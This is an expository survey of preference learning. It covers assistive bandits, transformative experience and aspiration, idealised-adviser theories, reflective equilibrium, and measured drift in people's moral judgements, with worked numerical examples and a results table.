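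Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, tried to recover what the person currently *believes* each option is worth, rather than its true value. In their model, the person is more likely to pick an option the better they think it is, allowing for how uncertain they are. This uncertainty depends on how often they have tried each option, which the observer can count. It also depends on their initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards, which the observer has to know. From these and the probability of each choice, the observer can calculate how much better the person believes one option is than another.

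Suppose a person is equally uncertain about coffee and tea, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each, and chooses between them according to a normal curve. If they order coffee 69% of the time, they believe it is better by 0.20, and if they order it 70% of the time, by 0.21. At 99% the gap is 0.93, and at 99.9% it is 1.24. A small error in the estimated probability therefore barely changes the inferred gap while the person is undecided, but changes it a lot once they have nearly settled on one drink. So an observer learns most about someone's beliefs while they are still exploring. But this is also when their choice probabilities change fastest, and the observer sees only one choice at each moment from which to estimate them.

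### The assistive bandit

All these observers only watch, so they can't help a person who never tries the drink they would like best. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) let the machine act. Their example is a robot that helps someone organise a desk while the person is still experimenting with layouts. The robot could show them a layout that is better for their posture, which they would never have tried alone.

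The model builds on the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms") whose average payoffs the player can learn only by trying them. If the arms are drinks, each round goes as follows:

1. The human suggests a drink, h_t, based on the drinks they have had so far and how much they enjoyed each.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and serves a drink, m_t, which may be a different one.
3. The human drinks it and receives a reward, r_t. The robot knows what it served but doesn't see the reward.

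Before the first round, θ is drawn at random. It sets each drink's average reward, and neither player sees it. If μ* is the average reward of the best drink and μ_m_t is that of the drink served in round t, the pair's regret after T rounds is Σ_t (μ* − μ_m_t), the reward they lost by not serving the best drink every time. Chan and colleagues also define an *inverse* bandit, in which the robot only watches.

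The robot makes the decision, but it can learn about the rewards only through the suggestions of the human, who has the evidence. Its task is therefore at least as hard as an ordinary bandit problem. The robot can always do as well as the human would alone by serving whatever they ask for, and in some cases it can do better.

### Why learners are harder to help than experts

Chan and colleagues began with a human who already knows the best drink but sometimes asks for another by mistake (Proposition 1). The robot can simply serve the drink the human has requested most often. If the human asks for the best drink with probability f* and for drink i with probability f_i, the pair's expected regret never exceeds

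Σ_i (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)²,

where the sum covers the worse drinks. For example, someone who prefers coffee might ask for it 80% of the time and for tea 20% of the time. The denominator is then 0.2, so the robot will serve tea at most five times on average, however long it works for them. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, which says that the chance of tea being ahead after t requests shrinks exponentially with t. The sum of those chances over all future days is therefore finite. In an ordinary bandit, where the player has to learn which arm is best, any strategy has a regret that grows at least logarithmically for some values of θ.

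For a human who is learning, Chan and colleagues first considered a weaker goal, *consistency*, which means that the average regret per round goes to zero. They proved that the robot can achieve it if the human is "noisily greedy", meaning that they most often ask for whichever drink has been best so far (Proposition 2). The robot needs a schedule for serving every drink infinitely often but ever more rarely. It could, for instance, serve the next drink in rotation on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which uses only 10 of the first 1,000 days. On all other days it serves the most requested drink. The scheduled days eventually give the human an accurate impression of every drink, so the best one becomes their most frequent request, and the schedule's effect on average regret becomes negligible. The robot makes up for the human exploring too little and smooths out their random errors.

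The schedule is essential because, without it, serving the most requested drink can fail permanently with a greedy learner (Proposition 4), although it is consistent if the person asks for the truly best drink most often (Proposition 3). Chan and colleagues prove the failure using a bandit with one familiar arm and one unfamiliar one. For example, tea might always be worth 0.5 to the person, while a cup of coffee is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Coffee is better on average, and the person tries it first. If that cup is bad, which happens with probability 0.3, the person asks for tea next, and a robot that breaks ties in favour of the latest request serves it. The person learns nothing more about coffee, so they ask for tea again, which puts tea ahead for good. From then on, the pair loses an average of 0.2 a day compared with choosing coffee.

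A learner's mistake can prevent the experience that would have corrected it. If a robot treats that mistake like an expert's slips, which are independent and so cancel out, the robot will help the mistake persist.

### Good learners and good communicators

Consistency doesn't measure how quickly the pair learns. The pair also doesn't always do better when the human is better at learning alone. Chan and colleagues found a counterexample in a very simple strategy called *win-stay-lose-shift*, in which the human asks for the last drink again if it was good and for one of the others at random if it was bad.

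This is a poor way to choose drinks. Suppose coffee is good 80% of the time and tea 50%. A person choosing between only these two will switch from coffee to tea after one cup in five and from tea to coffee after one cup in two, so about 29% of their drinks will be tea however long they continue. Their regret therefore grows in proportion to time.

But a human who follows this strategy reveals every reward to the robot. If the robot served coffee and the human asks for coffee again, the coffee was good, and if they ask for anything else, it was bad. The robot can therefore use any bandit strategy, including the optimal one. So when rewards are either 0 or 1, a human who plays win-stay-lose-shift and a suitable robot can match the best possible player who sees every reward (Proposition 5). The human doesn't have to ask for drinks they want. A code in which "tea" means that the last drink was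 bad and "coffee" means that it was good would work just as well.

Chan and colleagues generalised this using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another (Proposition 6). If the robot serves a wrong drink at time t with probability at most f, the human's suggestions up to then must carry at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits about which of the N drinks is best. With four drinks and an error rate of 10%, this is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits. Identifying one drink out of four with certainty takes 2 bits. The proof applies Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess something from an uninformative message. It also rounds in the robot's favour. Without the rounding, the same inequality requires about 1.4 bits if each drink is equally likely to be the best.

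The human's suggestions can't contain more information about the best drink than the rewards the human has experienced. So to get accurate suggestions, the robot has to make sure the human has tried enough drinks. It can't just infer the best drink from each request and serve it.

### What happened in simulation

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid 1 with a fixed probability, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and otherwise paid 0. They trained a neural network to assist each of several simulated humans and averaged the results over 100,000 runs. Besides win-stay-lose-shift, the simulated learners were:

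- *ε-greedy*, which picks the arm with the best record but chooses at random 10% of the time;
- *Thompson sampling*, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far;
- *UCL* (upper credible limit), which favours arms that might turn out to be good and adds some randomness, and which researchers have used to model people;
- the *Gittins index*, a nearly optimal strategy.

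They also included a noisy expert, who knows the best arm from the start but sometimes chooses at random.

A robot that knew the human's strategy reduced regret for all the learners except the Gittins index, which left almost no room for improvement. With the robot's help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5 over the 50 rounds, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training.

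They also measured how much each strategy's first five choices revealed about the best arm. Across twelve variants, the strategies that revealed more tended to have lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82). More predictable humans were generally easier to help, because the robot could infer the reasons for their choices.

The results were much worse when the robot had the wrong idea of the human. This table gives the change in total reward compared with no help, to one decimal place. The rows are the actual humans and the columns are the humans the robot was trained to assist:

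| Actual human | ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | Noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.1 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Thompson | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| UCL | 1.8 | −1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Gittins | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Noisy expert | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −3.1 | 1.5 |

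In 16 of the 30 mismatched pairs, the human would have been better off with a robot that gave them whatever they asked for. Preference learning usually assumes that the human is a noisy expert, and treating a learner this way did harm in four cases out of five. Some wrong models were fairly safe. For example, the robot trained for ε-greedy humans helped every learner except the nearly optimal one. The robot trained for the Gittins index, however, made things worse for every learner except UCL.

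The noisy-expert assumption also misled robots that only observed the person's choices. After five choices by an ε-greedy, Thompson or UCL learner, a robot that made this assumption gave the true rewards a lower probability density than it had before seeing any choices.

In another variant, the robot moved first in each round and either pulled an arm itself or let the human choose. It could therefore learn from the human's choices only by giving up control. The trained robot first *explored*, pulling all the arms about equally often to give the human a good sample. It then *observed* what the human chose, and finally *exploited* what it had learned by pulling the arm the human seemed to like best. A robot trained to assist a noisy expert skipped the exploration, since an expert already knows how much they like each arm.

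### Limits and later work

The bandit has no world state, so today's drink never affects which drinks are available tomorrow. Giles and Chan's learners act in a world with states and must learn how it works, but their observer can't intervene. Both studies also simulate the humans, and the table shows how much the results depend on simulating the right kind of learner.

Real people depart from textbook bandit strategies in well-documented ways, such as weighing losses more heavily than equal gains and overweighting small probabilities. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, gave a simulated human these biases. Their robot observes a little more than the one in the original model, because it can tell which of three kinds of outcome occurred, but not how much the human values each. It looks for values that would explain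 the human's past choices, given the biases, and then uses those values to choose without the biases.

They ran 300 trials of 300 rounds each. The results were weak, even though the robot knew the exact strength of every bias. When the riskier of two arms was better, the human alone earned 82.0, the human and robot together 84.1, and an unbiased player 100.4. The robot closed only about an eighth of the gap, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, caution helped. The human alone earned 161.4 and the pair 159.2, so the robot did slight but statistically significant harm.

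Koller and colleagues also had to treat risk aversion as a mistake. Someone who takes the safe arm may be misjudging the odds, or may dislike uncertainty enough to accept a lower expected reward to avoid it. As with the tea drinker, we can't tell which from their choices alone. If the dislike is part of θ, the robot overrides a preference when it "corrects" the choice.

The assistive bandit also doesn't account for people disliking being overruled. In it, a person who asks for tea and gets coffee enjoys the coffee as much as if they had ordered it. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a recommendation system whose user can reject its suggestions. The user rejects the clearly worse ones, learns from those they accept and never reports how much they enjoyed them. The system can still find the best option with probability at least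 1 − δ, but the number of interactions it needs grows in proportion to 1/δ. Cutting the risk of error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many interactions, and Yao and colleagues proved that no system can improve on this rate.

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) adds that people can judge an unfamiliar item better if they have tried similar ones. Someone who has drunk many kinds of coffee can give a useful answer about a new one, but their first reaction to green tea is much less reliable. A system that treats all feedback as equally noisy will give that reaction too much weight.

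All of this work assumes that θ is fixed. In these models, trying coffee reveals whether the person likes it but never changes what they like. The models are therefore a poor description of experiences that change the person who has to judge them.

### When neither player knows θ

Most later assistance games have kept CIRL's assumption that the human can see θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied one such game in which θ changes. Their assistant, unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, also sees the reward after every round.

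The office-supplies game, in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, shows how much the pair gains when the human knows θ. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the human knows θ and signals it well, the pair earns about 69.3 on average. If neither player knows θ, the human's first move gives the machine no information about it. Making 90 of one kind is worth 45 on average, so the machine does better to make 50 of each, which brings the pair's average total to 51, including the human's first move.

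If the uninformed human gets an extra turn at the start and can notice how much they value what they make, they can learn θ by making two paperclips, which are worth 2θ. They can then play the rest of the game as an expert, and the pair earns about 70.3. But they learn nothing by making one paperclip and one staple, which together are worth exactly 1 whatever θ is. In the original game, that was the best way to teach the machine when θ was close to 0.5. So the best move for learning one's own preferences can differ from the best move for showing them to someone else.

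Planning also becomes harder. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the players need to track only the current state and the machine's belief about θ, and the fast algorithm that Malik and colleagues developed relies on the human knowing θ. If the human is learning too, the machine also has to consider what they have experienced and what they have concluded from it. For example, a request for tea is stronger evidence of a lasting preference if the person has tried every drink than if they have only had one bad coffee.

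*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a broader class of games that can represent this situation, in which both players can receive private information repeatedly. If we make the person's tastes part of the hidden state, their enjoyment of each drink becomes one of their private observations. The assistive bandit is a simple case in which the human's strategy is fixed in advance. If the pair could choose both strategies together, and every drink were simply good or bad, they could do as well as a single player who sees everything by having the human use win-stay-lose-shift. With finer rewards, the human may be unable to communicate everything they observe, because choosing one drink out of four conveys at most 2 bits, while a rating on a ten-point scale can contain up to about 3.3 bits.

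The robot also has less reason to defer to someone who is still learning what they like. In CIRL, a clear request leaves no doubt about what the human wants, which is why Lazarski and Fisac could define a corrigible robot as one that the human can always steer to their intended goal. Someone who is still learning may have no such goal yet, or may have chosen tea because of one bad cup of coffee. A robot that knows this can help by serving coffee anyway, but to the human it looks just like a robot that has misunderstood how they learn.

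## How a person can reason towards values they do not yet hold

Someone trying coffee for the first time can judge it by tastes they already have. It is harder to see what reason a person could have to become a parent, join a religion or learn to love opera if they don't yet care about what these things offer. Their current values may not favour the change, and the values that would favour it are the ones they would acquire by making it.

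### The vampire and the parent

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. The vampires you have met love their new lives. One is an old friend who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting and now tells you that only a vampire can understand the value of being one.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are. A first taste of Vegemite, the Australian spread, is usually just epistemically transformative. Becoming a vampire is both, and so, for most people, is having a first child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues as follows:

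1. To choose rationally, you estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is, then take the option with the highest expected value. Rough estimates will do.
2. Our culture expects people to decide whether to have a child mainly by thinking about what it would be like for them.
3. No description can tell you what some experiences are like. Paul borrows the example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red.
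4. Having your first child is an experience of this kind, and looking after other people's children is too different to prepare you for it.
5. You therefore can't know, even roughly, how good it would be for you. You don't know which feelings and desires it would cause, or how intense they would be.
6. So you can't rationally decide in this way, whether you choose to have a child or to remain childless.

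The conclusion applies only to decisions made in this way. A couple who need more workers on their farm can still choose rationally whether to have children, and Paul doesn't say that anyone is wrong to have them or to be happy about it.

Decision theorists have rules for acting under ignorance, but Paul argues that these don't help. Under one rule, maximin, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an unfamiliar restaurant, you might order the steak because the seafood could be awful. But you can use maximin only if you know roughly how bad awful seafood is. With Vegemite, listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as the possible outcomes isn't enough, because you also need to know *how* delicious or disgusting.

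Personal transformation adds a difficulty that perfect foresight would not remove. You could know exactly what you prefer now and what you would prefer as a parent, and still not know which preferences to use. Diana faces the same problem, because she wants her trainer's nudges only once she is energised. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew reformulates decision theory to meet Paul's challenges, and has since proposed weighing a person's past, present and future preferences together.

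### Asking people who have done it

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, draws on personal experience to reject the fourth step. Harman had a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend raise a baby, and motherhood turned out much as Harman had expected. Prospective parents don't know whether their baby will sleep well, but many have a fair idea of what each possibility would be like.

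According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replied that Harman may already have had the relevant experience before becoming a mother. This preserves Paul's definition, but it means the argument doesn't apply to people with enough experience of this kind. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, goes further and suggests that very few experiences are epistemically transformative in Paul's strict sense.

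Harman also argues that you can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. If everyone who has opened a mysterious box reports an amazing experience that they can't describe, and they all seem to be living more fulfilling lives, you can rationally open it without any idea of what is inside. In the same way, someone who can't imagine parental love can ask parents, and people who have lived long lives without children, what they have found valuable.

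This is a good reply to the fifth step, but Paul objects that a person who relies on testimony is no longer choosing on the basis of what the experience would be like *for them*. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but stays childless because studies suggest that parents are less satisfied on average (the evidence is mixed). Paul finds it bizarre for Sally to give her own feelings no weight. But Sally could look for evidence about people like herself, as Harman suggests, which is less bizarre than following an average.

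It is hard to know who is like her. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by Sarah Moss about this problem. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is 50%. Perhaps nobody knows which traits make this kind of difference to how people experience parenthood.

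Testimony can also mislead because people become attached to the lives they have. Harman points out that parents can reasonably be glad they had a child they love even if their lives would have gone better without one. Harman thinks you can often detect this attachment by asking people what they base their judgement on. That is harder with vampires, because Dracula's bite may have changed what they count as a good answer. Similarly, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories now but would recommend them if he came to believe them. To trust such witnesses, you need some sign that their lives are better by a standard that the change didn't produce.

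### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of *revelation*, which means discovering what the new life is like and who you will become in it. You can value this discovery without knowing what you will discover, and it can be worthwhile even if the experience is painful. Paul values it for its own sake, whereas trying an unfamiliar option in a bandit problem is useful because it improves later choices. Her reason therefore still applies when the choice is irreversible and you won't get to choose again.

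The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two objections to Paul's account. Having a child to find out what it is like seems to neglect the child, although the same complaint applies to any purely self-interested reason for having one. Revelation also doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options, such as emigrating and starting a family, since both would be revealing. Agnes Callard makes the related criticism that Paul's account gives no way to value one revelation above another, so it seems to support becoming a vampire about as strongly as becoming a parent.

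Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul, suggested proceeding in small, reversible steps where possible. For example, a couple might live together before they marry. This is sensible advice, but some decisions, such as having a child, can't be divided into small steps.

### Aspiration

Callard thinks people usually acquire new values gradually and through their own effort, a process she calls *aspiration*. Her main example, which she discusses in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The value of classical music would be an excellent reason to attend, but the student can't see it yet, and a reason the student can already see, such as a good grade, has nothing to do with the music.

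Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) argues that the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, a provisional reason that stands in for one they can't fully grasp yet. The student knows that their appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. They might promise themselves chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, but the purpose of the chocolate is to help them listen. If the teacher offered full marks for skipping the symphony, a classmate who only wanted the grade would accept, while the aspiring listener would have reason to refuse. When bored, the classmate concludes that the music is dull, but the aspiring listener suspects that they are missing something.

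Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts aspiration with *self-cultivation*, in which people acquire skills or habits that serve values they already have, as when an opera lover learns Italian to follow the words. Aspiration also differs from a change that happens to someone, such as a new personality after a blow to the head, because aspirants work to bring about their own change.

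On this view, Paul's examples make the change look too sudden. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, Thomason explains that prospective parents imagine being parents, read about it and watch children with their own future in mind, so they may have begun to value parenthood well before they decide. This makes the decision easier to understand, but it doesn't show that they know what they are choosing.

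*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, objects that Callard's aspirants have an intellectual respect for their pursuits but no desire to engage in them. Real music students probably enjoy a few tunes already, are curious about the rest, and expect to like more, which would give them an ordinary reason to attend. This may well be true of many students, but it is less plausible for Callard's other main example, Alcibiades, who in Plato is torn between a political career and the wisdom Socrates offers. He might have to give up his present ambitions to get what he aspires to.

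Another objection comes from *internalism* about reasons, the view that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from your present motives could lead you to do it. An internalist can say that the music student already wants to appreciate music, so the class serves an existing desire. But someone can want to value music without yet valuing it, and this desire may be too vague for them to know what would satisfy it. They have to learn that from the music and the teacher.

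The aspirant must therefore trust that there is something worth learning. A recruit to a cult may also defer to teachers and treat boredom or doubt as a personal failing. Proleptic reasons have the same structure for the recruit and the music student, so both need independent evidence that their teachers are trustworthy.

### Commitment

Sometimes neither evidence nor effort settles what to do. Ruth Chang argues that people can then create a new reason by committing themselves. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, she gives the example of visiting Harry in hospital when his bedpan is full and the nurses are elsewhere. If you have been seeing Harry casually, the bedpan is the nurses' problem, but a commitment to him may give you a reason to empty it yourself.

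Chang argues that beliefs, desires and intentions can't explain this difference. Committing to Harry means *willing* his needs to be reasons for you. Chang compares this to making up a word. If you decide that "glig" means clear, interesting and insightful, it means that when you use it.

Chang limits this power by distinguishing *given* reasons, such as the reason not to cause needless suffering, from *voluntarist* reasons, which people create by willing them. If the given reasons favour one option overall, a voluntarist reason can never reverse that. It can exist only when the given reasons "run out", either because they don't settle which option is better or because they favour one by no definite amount. Without these limits, a mafioso could justify shooting a rival in the kneecaps by willing a reason to do it. With them, he may gain some reason to shoot, but he will still have more reason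 not to.

Chang thinks that reasons often run out, because many pairs of options are *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. For example, an extra $100 a year in law usually wouldn't settle a choice between careers in law and music, as it would if the two were exactly equal for you. By committing to music, you can make it the career you have most reason to pursue. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang says that such a choice itself changes who you are, whereas in Paul's cases the change comes from what happens afterwards.

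But if a person can create a reason by an act of will, they can remove it the same way. Chang accepts this and adds that leaving Harry can still have bad consequences, because he may have come to rely on you. *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* objects that willing alone can't explain why commitments matter in the way they do. It proposes that people who commit hold themselves accountable and so acquire an obligation to themselves.

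Commitment also achieves less than aspiration. It can give the music student a reason to keep attending, but it can't make the symphony sound better. Chang allows that someone can be committed to a husband she despises. If your given reasons clearly count against a new way of life, committing to it won't make it the rational choice.

### What a better-informed self would want

Other philosophers identify a person's true values with what that person would want if they knew more. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent.

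Firth's subject was moral judgement, but in 1979 Richard Brandt applied a similar test to a person's own desires. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit them as a child might lose this fear after considering in this way that most dogs are harmless. If the fear survived, it would count as rational.

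In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith treated the idealised self as an adviser. He argued that you have reason to do what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual circumstances, including your weaknesses. In one of his examples, a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that they would probably hit their opponent if they walked over to shake hands. A fully rational version of the player would shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave. Smith also expected that fully rational people would agree about what to want.

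Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) turned this kind of theory into a proposed goal for a powerful AI. The AI would act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to "the people we wished we were". In the simplest case, you want a diamond and ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so your extrapolated volition is for box B. "Coherent" means the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky also wanted it to hold back where the extrapolation became unpredictable or contradictory.

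The diamond case is easy because you already want the diamond and lack only one fact. Comparing whole lives is much harder. David Sobel argued in 1994 that an adviser would have to know what each life is like from the inside, which descriptions can't fully convey. The adviser might instead live the lives one after another. But someone who has been a jet-setter can't find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. Erasing the adviser's memory between lives would help, but the adviser would eventually need all the memories at once to compare them. Nobody knows whether this would produce one stable verdict. Sobel also worried that an adviser with such vast experience might think of our lives as we think of life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

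Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what a person learns from a life depends on their character. A timid person and a bold one would learn different things from the same expedition, and no single personality could appreciate every life as the people suited to it do. There may therefore be no such person as "you, fully informed". Even if there were, learning that much might change you so deeply that you would have no more reason to take that person's advice than the vampire's.

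Yudkowsky's phrase "the people we wished we were" partly answers Rosati, because it bases the idealisation on standards people already have. But those standards may be vague or mistaken about lives they have never tried. The objections are much weaker against modest corrections, such as telling someone which box contains the diamond.

### Reflective equilibrium

A person can also revise their values without imagining a perfect adviser. One way is a method that Nelson Goodman described for logic and John Rawls later named *reflective equilibrium*. The person starts with judgements they are confident about and looks for principles that would explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep. They continue until their judgements, principles and other beliefs about the world fit together.

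The trolley problem, which Duettmann (2023), in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, uses to introduce the conflict between moral theories, can serve as a short worked case:

1. You judge that it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person and not five, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five.
2. You consider the principle "minimise deaths". It conflicts with your judgement about pushing, which you are surer of, so you reject it.
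3. You try "never use a person as a means to save others". This fits both judgements, because diverting the trolley would save the five even if the other track were empty.
4. You test this principle on a new case, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the man in front of the trolley. The principle forbids pulling the lever, but you find that you would pull it.
5. You look for a difference between the lever and the push, and find only physical contact. You then read that people may have evolved an aversion to harming others at close quarters, and you decide that contact doesn't matter morally. You must now give up your judgement about either the push or the lever.

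If you give up your judgement about the push, you may return to "minimise deaths" and accept a conclusion that you firmly rejected at first. Someone else might decide that pulling the lever would be wrong and keep the second principle. Both of you would be consistent. Learning where a judgement came from doesn't settle whether to keep it either. As Duettmann points out, evolution has also influenced people's preference for their families over strangers. Some people might give up that preference after learning this, but many would keep it. Duettmann accepts that there may be as many equilibria as individuals.

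Reflection can therefore lead people to values they used to reject, but it needs judgements to start from. The music student may have no judgements about symphonies except that they are long. And if someone's starting judgements are terrible, making them consistent may leave the same mistakes in place.

### Which of these processes estimate a fixed θ?

Carroll and colleagues showed that a modeller can always define a fixed reward function by including the person's whole history in the state. We therefore need a stricter test for calling the result of a person's reasoning an estimate. An answer must have existed before the person started reasoning, and every sound way of looking for it must lead to the same one.

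Tasting Vegemite passes because it reveals how well the food suits the person's existing tastes. Asking parents what their lives are like also passes, as long as parenthood would reveal the person's tastes rather than replace them. Finding the diamond and self-cultivation both pass because the person's aim stays the same in each case.

Ideal-adviser theories are designed to pass the test, since they effectively define θ as whatever the adviser would want. But this works only if the adviser would reach a single verdict, and Sobel and Rosati doubt that would happen when the choice is between whole lives. Reflective equilibrium passes when a person would reach the same view whichever conflict they resolved first. In the trolley case they might not, and then the process partly creates the values it arrives at.

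Personal transformation fails the test because θ itself changes. Aspiration also fails by Callard's definition, because the aspirant acquires a new value. It is plausible that the music student had a hidden love of classical music all along if years of jazz lessons would have left the student indifferent to jazz, but not if they would have produced an equally deep love of it.

If Chang is right, commitment is the clearest case where more information about you wouldn't help. Someone who knew all your reasons before you committed to Harry still couldn't use them to settle whether to commit, because the deciding reason wouldn't exist until you created it.

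## Following preferences that drift over time

A music student who comes to love symphonies will start choosing different concerts, and an assistant that learned from the old choices will recommend the wrong ones. Trusting recent choices more than old ones makes sense if people's choices shift because their preferences do, but people also answer the same question differently from one day to the next because they are tired, distracted or torn.

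### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's moral judgements shift over a few days. For each pair of hypothetical patients, participants chose which one should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained from a transplant, years on the waiting list, the chance of rejecting the kidney, expected weekly working hours, obesity, drinking before diagnosis, and past violent crimes.

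The study had five sessions, about two days apart on average, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one feature favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

*Response stability* is the share of times a participant gave their more common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. People who considered more features or took longer to answer gave less stable answers.

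Keswani and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the changes aren't just random noise. But the link with difficulty is weak evidence for this. In the usual model of noise, people choose more reliably when one option is much better, so noise would also produce more changes in close cases.

*Model stability* measures whether a participant seems to follow the same rule in different sessions. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers, used the models from two sessions to predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and counted how often the predictions agreed. They then corrected for chance:

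model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. A model fitted to only 60 answers is imprecise, so two sessions would produce somewhat different models even if the person never changed. But stability also tended to be lower between sessions that were further apart, a weak correlation (−0.12) that imprecision alone doesn't explain.

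Splitting the 404 participants at the median of each measure gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They began with fairly simple rules and relied more and more on the features they cared about most. |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They began with more complex rules and simplified them too. |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They weighed many features throughout, with little change. |
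| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They had the most complex rules and kept changing how much each feature counted. |

Instability made people harder to predict. A neural network trained separately on each participant had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors in every group. Predictions for the people who were unstable on both measures also got worse as the training data aged, a trend that was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

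These results come from participants who returned for several sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who dropped out may have been less consistent, or just busier. The study also lasted two weeks at most, so it provides little evidence about how moral views change over years. The participants were lay people judging imaginary patients, and they might have answered differently if a real person's life had depended on it.

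### Giving old choices less weight

Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee once a day. The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of choosing coffee is

σ(r_coffee − r_tea), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The learner fits the rewards r that make the observed choices most likely. With only two drinks, the fitted probability of coffee is the share of days on which the person chose it. If they drink tea for 80 days and then coffee for 20, this share is 20%, so the learner still predicts tea. It won't predict coffee until the person has drunk it for more than 80 days.

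Exponential down-weighting speeds this up:

1. Record when the person made each choice.
2. Pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and give a choice from k days ago the weight γ^k. If γ is 0.95, today's choice counts as 1, a choice from two weeks ago as about 0.49, and one from 100 days ago as about 0.006.
3. Fit the same model, multiplying each choice's contribution by its weight.

After 20 days of coffee, the weighted share of coffee is now about 65%. The learner would already have switched on the fourteenth day.

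Giving older choices less weight leaves the learner with less data. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95, so a lifetime of daily choices counts for no more than 20 fresh ones. When γ is 0.8, the learner switches after four days of coffee but has only five choices' worth of data.

Suppose the person's taste never changes and they have a 70% chance of choosing coffee each day. After 100 days, a learner that weighs all their choices equally will typically misjudge that chance by about 5 percentage points. The typical error is about 7 points with a γ of 0.95 and about 15 with a γ of 0.8. γ should therefore be low for someone whose taste changes often and high for someone whose taste is steady but whose choices are erratic. A *sliding window*, which gives full weight to the most recent choices and ignores the rest, involves the same trade-off.

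### Training language models on drifting preferences

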